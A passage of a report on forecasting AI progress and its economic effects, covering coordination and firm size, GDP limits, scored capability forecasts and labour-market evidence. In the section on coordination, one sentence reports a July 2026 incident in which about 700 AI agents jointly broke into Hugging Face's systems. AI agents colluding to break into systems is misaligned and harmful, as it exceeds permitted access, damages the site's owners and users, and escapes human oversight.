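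Coordination determines how large a firm can usefully grow. Adding people lets them specialise, but it also brings meetings and misunderstandings. In the paper's example, output per worker peaks at a firm size of

*m* = 1.75 / (1 − *c*) − 1,

where *c* measures coordination. People have a *c* of about 0.75, which gives a best size of six. At 0.9 it is about 16, at 0.99 it is 174, and at 1 there is no best size, because a larger firm always produces more per worker. Better competence raises everyone's output but leaves the best size alone. If AI gets past a *c* of 1, a single giant AI firm can take over any market large enough to absorb what it makes.

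Jobs can disappear gradually or all at once. In one simulation, Imas and colleagues raise AI's task skills from 3 to 3.4 while people and AI work in the same firm, and the number of human specialists falls smoothly to zero. In another, they hold task skills at 4 and raise coordination. All twelve specialists keep their jobs until coordination reaches about 0.85, when AI-only firms become cheaper than human-only firms and all twelve lose their jobs. This is well below the threshold of 1, so an abrupt change doesn't require AI to coordinate perfectly.

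On this account, large gains on tests have had small effects on the economy because AI agents have become more competent but no better at coordinating. Imas and colleagues cite studies from 2025 in which teams of AI agents failed 41 to 87 percent of tasks, and in which adding agents made sequential planning 39 to 70 percent worse. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown attributed less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to agents working together. Imas and colleagues also count as a breakdown in coordination the July 2026 incident in which some 700 agents jointly broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. But the incident could just as well be a sign that agents can already coordinate in large numbers, though toward the wrong goal.

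The model is deliberately simple, with made-up numbers and a formula its authors call "a little 'ad hoc'". They stress that its scenarios are not forecasts, and it does not give a growth rate. But it shows that a smooth capability trend need not go together with a smooth economic trend. A forecaster would miss a threshold by fitting a line to AI's economic effects so far, or by extending METR's time horizons, because those measure what a system can do alone. No comparable series exists for coordination, and nobody knows the value of *c* for today's systems.

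### What GDP leaves out

Some of AI's benefits would not appear in GDP even if every forecast of capability came true, because GDP counts what people buy at market prices. If someone drafts a will with a free chatbot instead of paying a lawyer $500, they have the will and keep the money, but GDP reflects only the lawyer's lost income. For the same reason, Korinek and colleagues assign no value to AI that people use at home.

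The economist Philip Trammell thinks gaps of this kind, including free products, housework and health, could in principle be fixed. He sees a deeper problem in treating GDP as a measure of prosperity, which relies on the assumption that everyone has the same tastes and divides their spending in the same proportions however rich they become. That assumption would be much less realistic in an economy many times richer than today's. Real GDP also weights each product by its share of spending, so when something becomes nearly free, further increases in its quantity add little to GDP growth, however much people value them. GDP could therefore grow slowly while people make large gains in what they can do and have, so a forecast of one is not necessarily a forecast of the other.

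## Scoring past forecasts of what AI would be able to do

Forecasters have extrapolated trends in other technologies for decades, and since about 2021 they have also made numerical predictions of AI benchmark scores. Enough of those forecasts have reached their target dates to give a rough idea of how far to trust a capability trend and whether forecasters tend to overestimate or underestimate progress.

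### Trend lines in other technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested trend lines on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to polystyrene and Japanese beer. They made 6,391 forecasts by taking a technology's average yearly change in cost over a past five-year period and extending it up to 20 years ahead, then compared each forecast with the actual cost.

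Their model assumes that the logarithm of cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock, and that the shocks accumulate. If *K* is the size of a typical yearly shock, *m* the number of years in the record and *τ* the number of years ahead, the expected squared error is roughly

*K*² × (*τ* + *τ*² / *m*).

The *τ* inside the brackets represents future shocks, which would cause errors even if the forecaster knew the true rate of progress. The *τ*²/*m* represents error in estimating that rate, and it is the larger term when the forecast covers a longer period than the past data. Actual errors grew with the horizon much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts because a year of above-average progress tended to be followed by another.

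AI trends have short records. METR's time-horizon series covered about six years when Kwa and colleagues published it. By the formula, a five-year forecast from a six-year record has a typical error of 3.0 yearly shocks, compared with 2.4 from a 30-year record. The faster doubling of recent years has only about two years of data, which raises the typical error of a five-year forecast to 4.2 shocks.

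Shocks are also larger for technologies that improve quickly. The time horizon has grown 3.3-fold a year over the long run, faster than anything in Farmer and Lafond's data. Extrapolating their fitted relationship to that rate gives a typical yearly shock of a factor of 2.5, so a five-year forecast from six years of data would usually be too high or too low by a factor of about 17. That is about four doublings, which at seven months each moves the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only a little over two years.

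Starting from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 and doubling every seven months, the trend reaches 12 hours in November 2026. The newest systems had reached about 40 hours by then, which was 3.3 times as long and about a year ahead of the trend. The formula gives a typical error of a factor of 3.7 for a forecast that far ahead, so a miss of this size is ordinary.

Two features of the study make extrapolating trends look more reliable. First, Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved over the whole record, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster in the 1960s could not have known to leave nuclear power out. Second, they forecast the cost of products that mostly stayed the same, which is easier than forecasting a list of abilities. They also found that progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast beyond about 11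 years, though few of their records were long enough to test this well.

Changing the extrapolation formula does little to improve forecasts. In 2013 Bela Nagy and colleagues compared several formulas on nearly the same data. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes their finding that Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law not far behind. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage with every doubling of cumulative production, while under Moore's law it falls by a fixed percentage every year. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) adds that the two laws usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts. A forecast that extrapolates AI progress against computing power should therefore not be counted as independent confirmation of one that extrapolates it against time.

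Farmer and Lafond argue against relying on experts alone because experts share information, follow one another and may have interests at stake. Forecasts of US nuclear costs, for example, were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. However, their paper does not directly test trends against experts, and they recommend using both. In one of their own examples, solar energy, the trend in cost has held up much better than the trend in use. They noted that solar, at its past rate of growth, could supply 20 percent of all energy by 2027. In 2024 it supplied only about 7 percent of the world's electricity, even though panels had kept getting cheaper.

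### The jump on MATH

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley researcher, paid for forecasts on four AI benchmarks, including MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems that his group had built. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for prizes of $5,000 per question. Steinhardt scored the first round in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022).

When the forecasters started, the best AI system scored 6.9 percent on the MATH benchmark. They predicted 12.7 percent for June 2022, and the actual score was 50.3 percent. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level, they predicted 57.1 percent and the actual score was about 68 percent. They had assigned very low probabilities to scores that high. Progress was somewhat faster than they expected on a video benchmark, and somewhat slower on one that tests whether image classifiers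 withstand deliberate tampering.

Steinhardt had thought the forecasters too bold for predicting that AI would score just over 50 percent on MATH in 2025, but AI reached that level in 2022. He also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, about $2,500 for a separate forecast. The 2022 result was already around the 75th percentile of what the group expected for 2026.

Google's Minerva raised the best score on MATH from about 7 percent to 50 percent on the day the forecasting question closed. The forecast was 12.7 percent, which would have looked slightly too optimistic if Google had published a day later. A trend line would not have helped, because researchers had tried only a couple of models on MATH and there was hardly a trend to extend.

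A year later, in July 2022, Steinhardt made his own forecasts. He listed the improvements he thought likely, such as larger models and better prompting, estimated how many points each would add, and published probabilities for June 2023. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. The Hypermind forecasters again missed badly on MMLU. Their median was 72.5 percent, when Steinhardt estimated that just combining two published techniques would give 74.2. He ranks himself level with the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus and ahead of general-purpose forecasters, but cautions that this rests on two questions.

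### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 drew 169 participants, including specialists and *superforecasters*, people with a verified record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the 38 questions that have come due. The table shows the probability each group gave to AI results that later occurred.

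| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four surprises are closer to one, because anyone who underestimated language models would have been wrong on all four. Multiplying the experts' figures gives a 0.2 percent chance of all four happening, but that calculation assumes they were independent. MATH and MMLU were also used in Steinhardt's contest, so the two studies overlap.

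The same people were too optimistic about other technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and climate experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and climate experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Their low AI forecasts therefore did not come from a general habit of underestimating technology.

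Over all 38 questions, individual participants did not beat two trivial rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat the trend rule either. People usually cite this finding to favor trend lines over experts. It is weaker evidence than it sounds because, as the Forecasting Research Institute points out, many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change works well for questions about nuclear weapons, but it would have done very badly on the MATH benchmark.

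### Forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI's results for 2025, and 421 replied. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts with the outcomes.

| Measure, end of 2025 | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human expert baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
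| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These are good forecasts, and they were too high on some benchmarks and too low on others. The FrontierMath figure is a little less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 scored 24 percent while the survey was still open. On Cybench, many respondents seem not to have extended the existing trend, judging by their explanations. Some argued that the benchmark was hard, and others that companies would avoid advertising their models' hacking skills.

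Respondents were unusually bullish, with half expecting machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Those who expected this before 2030 forecast the year no more accurately than those who expected it later, and even these bullish respondents underestimated revenue by almost half. Tripling a corrected starting figure of $6.4 billion, as the more optimistic respondents did, gives only $19 billion.

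*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research during 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of that year. Two of its authors graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) and estimated that real progress was about 65 percent of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they raised the estimate to about 75 percent, based on preliminary data.

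The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 percent to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best system got 74.5. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. The overall score depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo took averages by category and got 58 to 66 percent, while averaging the 15 individual predictions gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84. However, seven of those 15 predictions concern computing power, which is easier to foresee than what AI will be able to do with it.

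Grades for time horizon forecasts can depend on which version of the forecast is used. METR's 80 percent horizon is advancing at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central run of the forecasting model behind the scenario, but at 0.66 times the pace shown by the curve on the group's published chart, which contained an error.

*AI 2027* and Greenblatt (2025) both overestimated AI progress in 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt says he had found the arguments for very fast progress that year reasonably compelling and thought it might mean an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5 came out that month with a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes.

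### A forecast withdrawn within weeks

By early 2026, forecasters were instead being surprised by how fast AI was improving. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes successive models exceeding its author's expectations. In January, METR's Ajeya Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of less than 15 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than 40. She explains in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that the long-run trend alone pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, and that she had raised her estimate in case the recent speed-up was real. After Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, she guessed that the time horizon would be above 100 hours by the end of the year.

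The newest systems were at about 40 hours in November, so the January forecast looks better than she thought. The outcome is near the top of her original range, where a well-calibrated forecaster should expect one outcome in five to land. The March correction seems to have overshot. She adjusted the trend in the right direction, but by too little. These comparisons are loose because the human times for METR's longest tasks are estimates and the mix of those tasks has changed.

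Cotra had also made ten forecasts about specific feats. She gave five easier ones about an 80 percent chance each of happening in 2026 and five harder ones about 20 percent each, which implies five successes in total. She scored them in mid-August in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). AI had clearly finished a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old and solved the hardest problem at that summer's Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably made a passable visual novel from a one-paragraph request. She judged that one of the harder forecasts, a publishable paper in a top mathematics or computer science venue, had come true "in spirit" because AI had settled more than a dozen open questions, though it might not write them up well enough. Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted.

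AI was only roughly on track to meet Cotra's forecasts for logistics and video. She had given an 80 percent chance that an AI agent could organise a child's birthday party, but it remained unclear whether one could, and planning a wedding for 100 guests was plainly beyond it. She says she chose feats partly because they were easy to specify, and that easily specified tasks suit AI. A list of party-planning and client-management feats might have led to the opposite conclusion about whether she was too cautious.

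### Extrapolating over decades

Long-range forecasts depend heavily on which trend is extrapolated. Ray Kurzweil based his 1999 prediction of human-level AI by 2029 on the exponential growth in computing power per dollar. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson instead asked AI researchers how much of the distance to human ability their subfields had covered in the past 20 years. A typical answer was 5 to 10 percent, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, covering the rest would take two to four centuries.

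Hanson's method implies that between 2012 and now AI covered only another 3.5 to 7 percent of the distance to human level. That is very hard to reconcile with AI systems getting full marks at the 2026 Olympiad. Kurzweil's date is still three years away, but it no longer looks eccentric. The two forecasts probably fared differently because Kurzweil extrapolated computing power per dollar, a measured quantity that turned out to matter a great deal for AI, while Hanson extrapolated researchers' guesses about the "percentage of the way to human level," which has no unit.

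Kurzweil was much less accurate about how people would live with the technology. For example, he expected keyboards to be rare by 2019. When the researcher Stuart Armstrong had volunteers grade about a hundred of Kurzweil's predictions for that year, they judged more than half of them false.

### Dates that keep moving

Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year for their scenario, though their median dates were later. As evidence came in during 2025, they moved the dates later. By February 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding was 2029 and Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s. The dates then moved earlier. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed the dates only slightly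 but reduced the model's reliance on time horizons, because nobody knows which horizon would correspond to automating a programmer's job.

The largest shift came on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers by the end of 2027, provided that companies don't deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

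Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. They convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Less than three months earlier, under even the most aggressive version of their model, a speed-up that large had less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November. They conclude that the model was wrong but have not settled on why. A result that unlikely is also a reason to doubt the measurement, and METR's range for the total speed-up was wide. Several of their simpler extrapolations also point to late 2027 or 2028. Not all of these depend on METR's figure, but one uses AI developers' reports of how much faster they work, and such reports have been unreliable before.

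A broader group of experts and superforecasters gave much later dates in the spring. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. These dates are more than 20 years later than the narrower group's, even though outperforming 90th-percentile professionals should be easier than beating top experts.

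Timing may explain part of the gap. The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May, before the summer's results in mathematics and METR's report on Anthropic, and its members had already raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months. The wording also matters, because the date for *every* occupation is the date for the hardest one. In 2022, experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, and the AI Futures Project overestimated progress in 2025, which suggests correcting both groups' forecasts toward the middle. But these errors don't show how much to correct a forecast that looks twenty times as far ahead.

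### Trend lines against judgement

The best evidence for extrapolating simple trends in AI comes from forecasters who departed from a trend and did worse. Greenblatt and *AI 2027* expected progress well above the trend in 2025, and actual progress fell short of their forecasts. Many forecasters who ignored the trend on Cybench guessed far too low. Julian Schrittwieser extended METR's trend line to forecast that AI would work full eight-hour days by mid-2026, which came true in February with Claude Opus 4.6, if a 50 percent success rate is enough. But MATH had no usable trend in 2022, and Cotra's judgement predicted the 2026 time horizon better than the long-run trend did. Steinhardt's second forecast also did well by reasoning about causes. This record supports starting with the trend and making modest adjustments for known causes. It doesn't show that trends predict better than well-informed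 people, because hardly anyone has scored the two on the same AI questions.

Most forecasts made in 2021 and 2022 predicted much slower progress than occurred. Errors since then have been less consistent. The AI Digest median forecast was close on most benchmarks, *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred, and progress in 2026 has again exceeded most expectations. A forecaster who now raises predictions by a fixed amount to correct for past pessimism is extrapolating from about two episodes, the rise of language models in 2022 and the speed-up of 2026.

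Forecasts can also be scored only on questions with measurable answers. This favours benchmarks with automatic grading over tasks such as wedding planning. Automatically graded tasks are the easiest for companies to train on, and people tend to write these benchmarks when scores are low and have room to rise. Bolder claims about the economy or superintelligence take longer to check. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) reviewed eight major predictions from Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay. It found three on track and one clearly wrong, the expectation that open-source models would fade, and could not settle the other four. Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 can be checked soon. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put its likelihood at around 6 percent.

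A good short-term record also doesn't show whose long-term forecasts to trust. People who agree on next year's benchmark scores can still disagree by decades about what those scores will lead to. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the questions resolved so far was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of risks by 2100. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines soon did about as well as those who expected them late.

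## Scoring past forecasts of what AI would do to work and growth

Economic forecasts are harder to score than forecasts of test results because scoring them means comparing the actual economy with one without AI, which economists can only estimate. By late 2026, they estimated AI's effect on US output at around 1 percent or less. At least half of that comes from building data centres and from the stock market boom around them.

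### Growth from building AI

US spending on data centres and the equipment inside them is about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, the Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy to estimate the effect of spending above the 2015–2022 trend. He estimated that this extra spending had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026.

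The effect is small because of imports. GDP counts investment but subtracts imports, so a company that buys a $100 server from abroad leaves GDP unchanged. Spending above the trend had reached 1.3 percent of GDP, and Furman assumes that three-quarters of it went on imports, which leaves about 0.3 percent. Rising share prices have added about as much by encouraging people to spend more. Together the two booms have raised GDP by about 0.6 percent and lowered unemployment by 0.3 percentage points.

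This boost does not depend on AI being useful, since building the data centres would have raised growth just as much if they had then sat idle. In Furman's simulation, an end to both booms lowers growth by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second. Anyone who cites the 0.6 percent as early evidence of AI's effect on productivity is confusing spending on AI with gains from it.

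Furman had earlier calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up 4 percent of GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 percent of its growth, as Fortune (2025) reported. That calculation doesn't subtract imported equipment or account for what would have replaced the spending. Furman warned that growth without the boom would probably not have been close to zero, since interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower. Estimates that compare actual spending with a trend are much smaller. Panday and Gruenwald, in *Data center investment moves macro needle*, put the gain at about 0.5 points of GDP in the second quarter of 2025, using a broader category that includes software, research and power. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) likewise find a large boost to demand in 2025 and a smaller one to GDP.

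Data-centre spending is also small compared with what some forecasts require. The "substantial" scenario by Korinek and colleagues requires about $16 trillion of extra capital by 2030. At the present rate, three and a half years of data-centre spending would total $2.9 trillion, before depreciation. The rate is still rising, but other private investment has fallen from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent.

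### Growth from using AI

Output per hour in US nonfarm businesses rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). In manufacturing the rate was 0.3 percent. Quarterly figures vary widely. Over the year to that quarter, productivity across all nonfarm businesses grew by 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, so the annual rate in the other three quarters averaged about 1.6 percent.

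These figures reflect everything that affects productivity, and economists disagree about AI's share. Carollo and colleagues trace the recent pickup to older causes but still expect AI to have large effects eventually. In July 2026 Furman told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that productivity had grown by 2.1 percent a year since the end of 2019, and that AI might have contributed about half a percentage point in total (*AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, 2026). Productivity rose by about 14 percent over that period, so AI would account for roughly a thirtieth of the increase, though this is an informed guess. In November Furman called the signs of AI in the productivity data "debatable and not large".

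Others think the effect is already visible. In February 2026 the government cut its estimate of job growth in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. If fewer people produced the same output, each must have produced more, and Erik Brynjolfsson wrote in the *Financial Times* that the AI productivity take-off was "finally visible" (Fortune, February 2026). But the 403,000 jobs removed from the estimate are about a quarter of one percent of US employment, so the revision alone adds only about a quarter of a point to productivity. Imas had said in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that AI's gains were not yet showing up in national statistics, but he changed his mind in March after a large upward revision.

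Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, however, told Yicai that by his calculation TFP did not contribute to the growth in labour productivity in 2024 and 2025, and that it fell in 2026. If he is right, workers have produced more mainly because they have more equipment. His figures are not conclusive, because he spoke before the strong third quarter and TFP estimates can be revised substantially.

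Surveys of executives disagree about whether AI has raised productivity. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no effect on employment or productivity. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports that US executives in a separate survey said AI had raised productivity and expected larger gains, especially in finance and highly skilled services. The measured gains were smaller than the ones executives perceived. Developers studied by METR also overestimated how much AI had helped them, which is a reason to trust the measurements more. But Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues offer another explanation for the gap, that the extra output arrives later.

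Baslandze and colleagues also found that the gains seem to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cost-cutting. If this holds up, Acemoglu's formula leaves out the main way firms are benefiting so far, because it counts only savings on existing tasks.

### Young workers in the United States

Effects on jobs could appear earlier than effects on output, because an employer can stop hiring within weeks. The most detailed US evidence comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026). They used records from the payroll company ADP, covering January 2021 to June 2026, for a fixed set of firms that together employed 3.5 to 5 million people. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by exposure to AI, using ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, and tracked employment by age within each group.

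They found no economy-wide loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by 6 percent overall and by 4 percent in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by 10 percent in the other three. Employment of exposed young workers is therefore 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), compared with a shortfall of 15 percent in July 2025. The shortfall comes from reduced hiring, since young workers in exposed jobs are no more likely than before to leave or lose them.

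Critics have blamed high interest rates, overhiring by technology companies and remote work (Fortune, June 2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by adjusting for each and then comparing the occupations most and least exposed to AI. The intervals below are calculated from their standard errors.

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
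| None | −17.9 points | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −20 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the gap, but adjusting for education halves it, and the remainder could be due to chance. Young graduates may have had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may harm their prospects because it does the kind of work they learned in college, in which case the adjustment removes part of the real effect. The gap also began to move before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic, and it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. In favor of an AI effect, the losses occur mainly in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks, and they shrink steadily with age, which the rival explanations don't predict.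 Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as early indicators and don't claim to have shown cause.

The gap is large for the people affected but small relative to the economy. The two most exposed groups included 57 percent of young workers in 2022, so a 21-point gap amounts to about 12 percent of young workers' employment. Young workers make up less than a tenth of the sample, so the total is below 1.2 percent of jobs. A change of that size could easily go unnoticed in national employment figures.

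### The same workers in Denmark

Payroll records don't show which firms use AI, so for *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to government records of pay and hours. The survey covered 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants and journalists. The researchers compared chatbot users with similar non-users, before and after ChatGPT's release.

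A study of chatbot use found no effect on workers' earnings or hours, and its estimates were precise enough to rule out average changes of more than 2 percent. This held even for people who used chatbots daily and reported large gains, probably because 85 percent of users spent the time they saved on other work tasks. Users switched occupations somewhat more often, and pay for those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than for other workers, but too few switched to change the average.

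Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI also fell in Denmark, but the trend was the same in workplaces that encouraged chatbots as in those that did not. If AI were replacing junior staff directly, the decline should be steeper where employers had brought AI in.

The Danish study is the best evidence against blaming AI for the fall in junior hiring, though it has gaps. Its records end in December 2024, when employers had chatbots but few capable agents, and the US shortfall has kept growing since. Because the study compares firms, it also misses anything that affects all of them, such as employers without AI postponing hiring because they expect to have it soon. It doesn't measure productivity, because the available financial records stop in 2022, so Danish workers could have become more productive while their employers kept the gain. Together, the two studies provide strong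 evidence that conditions have changed for young people in exposed jobs, but much weaker evidence that AI is the cause.

In May 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. The one-year mark has passed, with employment down 11 percent among young workers exposed to AI and no general displacement. The forecast runs to 2030, so it has not failed yet, but most of the change would have to come in the remaining years.

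### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won a Nobel Prize, said "people should stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would do the job better within five to ten years (CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*). He called this "completely obvious" (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*). The ten years have passed, and American radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025. Hinton has since said he spoke too broadly.

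As early as 2017, a model called CheXNet, trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has since cleared more than 700 radiology models. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, Mousa traces what happened between those test results and use in hospitals.

Each radiology model does one task on one kind of image, such as checking a chest scan for nodules. A radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a day's work. About 60 percent of the models are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of scans.

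Accuracy also drops outside test conditions. Developers train and test models on clear images with an undisputed diagnosis, often from a single hospital, and performance can fall by as much as 20 percentage points at another hospital. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

Doctors using a model don't necessarily do better than doctors without one. Early software for reading mammograms did well in trials, won FDA approval in 1998, and by 2010 was used on about 74 percent of US mammograms. A study of 430,000 screenings then found that clinics using the software did 20 percent more biopsies without detecting more cancer. In a 2004 experiment, specialists using the software caught about half of the cancers, compared with 68 percent for specialists without it, apparently because the software's users took the absence of a warning as reassurance. Today's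 tools are much better, but false alarms still take time. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can slow radiologists down because they have to check everything it flags. In a 2024 survey by the American College of Radiology, 46 percent of respondents said AI's accuracy met their expectations (Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026)).

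A hospital that wanted to let a model work alone would then face regulatory and insurance barriers. The FDA requires far stronger evidence for software that works without a doctor, and insurers often refuse to cover a diagnosis that no physician has signed. One of the few systems allowed to work alone checks diabetics for eye disease, and it must reject blurred photographs and refer those patients to a specialist.

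Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. A 2012 study at three hospitals found that radiologists spent 36 percent of their time on it and the rest on tasks such as supervising examinations and talking to other doctors. If AI did all the reading, hospitals would need 36 percent fewer hours of radiologists' time for the same number of scans. But doctors order more scans when they become cheaper and faster. US imaging per insured patient rose by 60 percent between 2000 and 2008, as hospitals moved from film to digital images. Another 60 percent rise would bring the hours needed to 0.64 × 1.6 = 1.02 times the original number, which would cancel the saving. The 36 percent figure may be out of date, since many radiologists now read scans remotely and do little else. Also, not all of the 60 percent rise came from faster images.

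Headcounts understate how wrong the forecast was, because training places limit the supply of radiologists. The number of practising radiologists grew by only 12 percent between 2010 and 2022, to 38,306, barely faster than the population, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth*. Training places grew by about a third between 2010 and 2025. Pay and vacancies are better measures of demand. Mousa reports record vacancy rates and an average income 48 percent higher in 2025 than in 2015, or about 9 percent higher after inflation.

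The case is good evidence against predicting job numbers directly from benchmark results. Hinton was roughly right about the benchmark, but his forecast failed at almost every later step. The case is weaker evidence about other occupations. *Radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs* argues that liability and regulation make radiology a special case, and a software company needs no licence to let AI write code. Mousa contrasts radiology with content moderation, where machines make 94 percent of decisions at Facebook and 98 percent at Instagram. The radiology models of the past decade were also narrow. A general system that could write a full report on any scan would remove the first obstacle, and perhaps the second, but the legal obstacles would remain.

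### The 47 percent

In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, at Oxford, estimated that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk of automation. They and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled 70 occupations by hand as either fully automatable or not. Frey and Osborne then fitted a statistical model to those labels, using traits such as how much originality, persuasion or manual dexterity an occupation needs, and used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. The 47 percent is the share of workers in occupations with a probability above 70 percent.

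Frey and Osborne estimated what this report calls exposure: the share of jobs that could technically be automated, "perhaps" within a decade or two, which runs until 2033. They wrote that they were not estimating how many jobs would actually go. Many people still read their estimate as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear. As a forecast of job losses, it would be doing very badly, because US employers had about 136 million people on their payrolls in 2013 and about 159 million in 2025.

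Even as an estimate of exposure, the number depends heavily on treating each occupation as a single unit. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used data on individual workers' tasks and got 9 percent, because they found that most people in "automatable" occupations also do tasks that are hard to automate.

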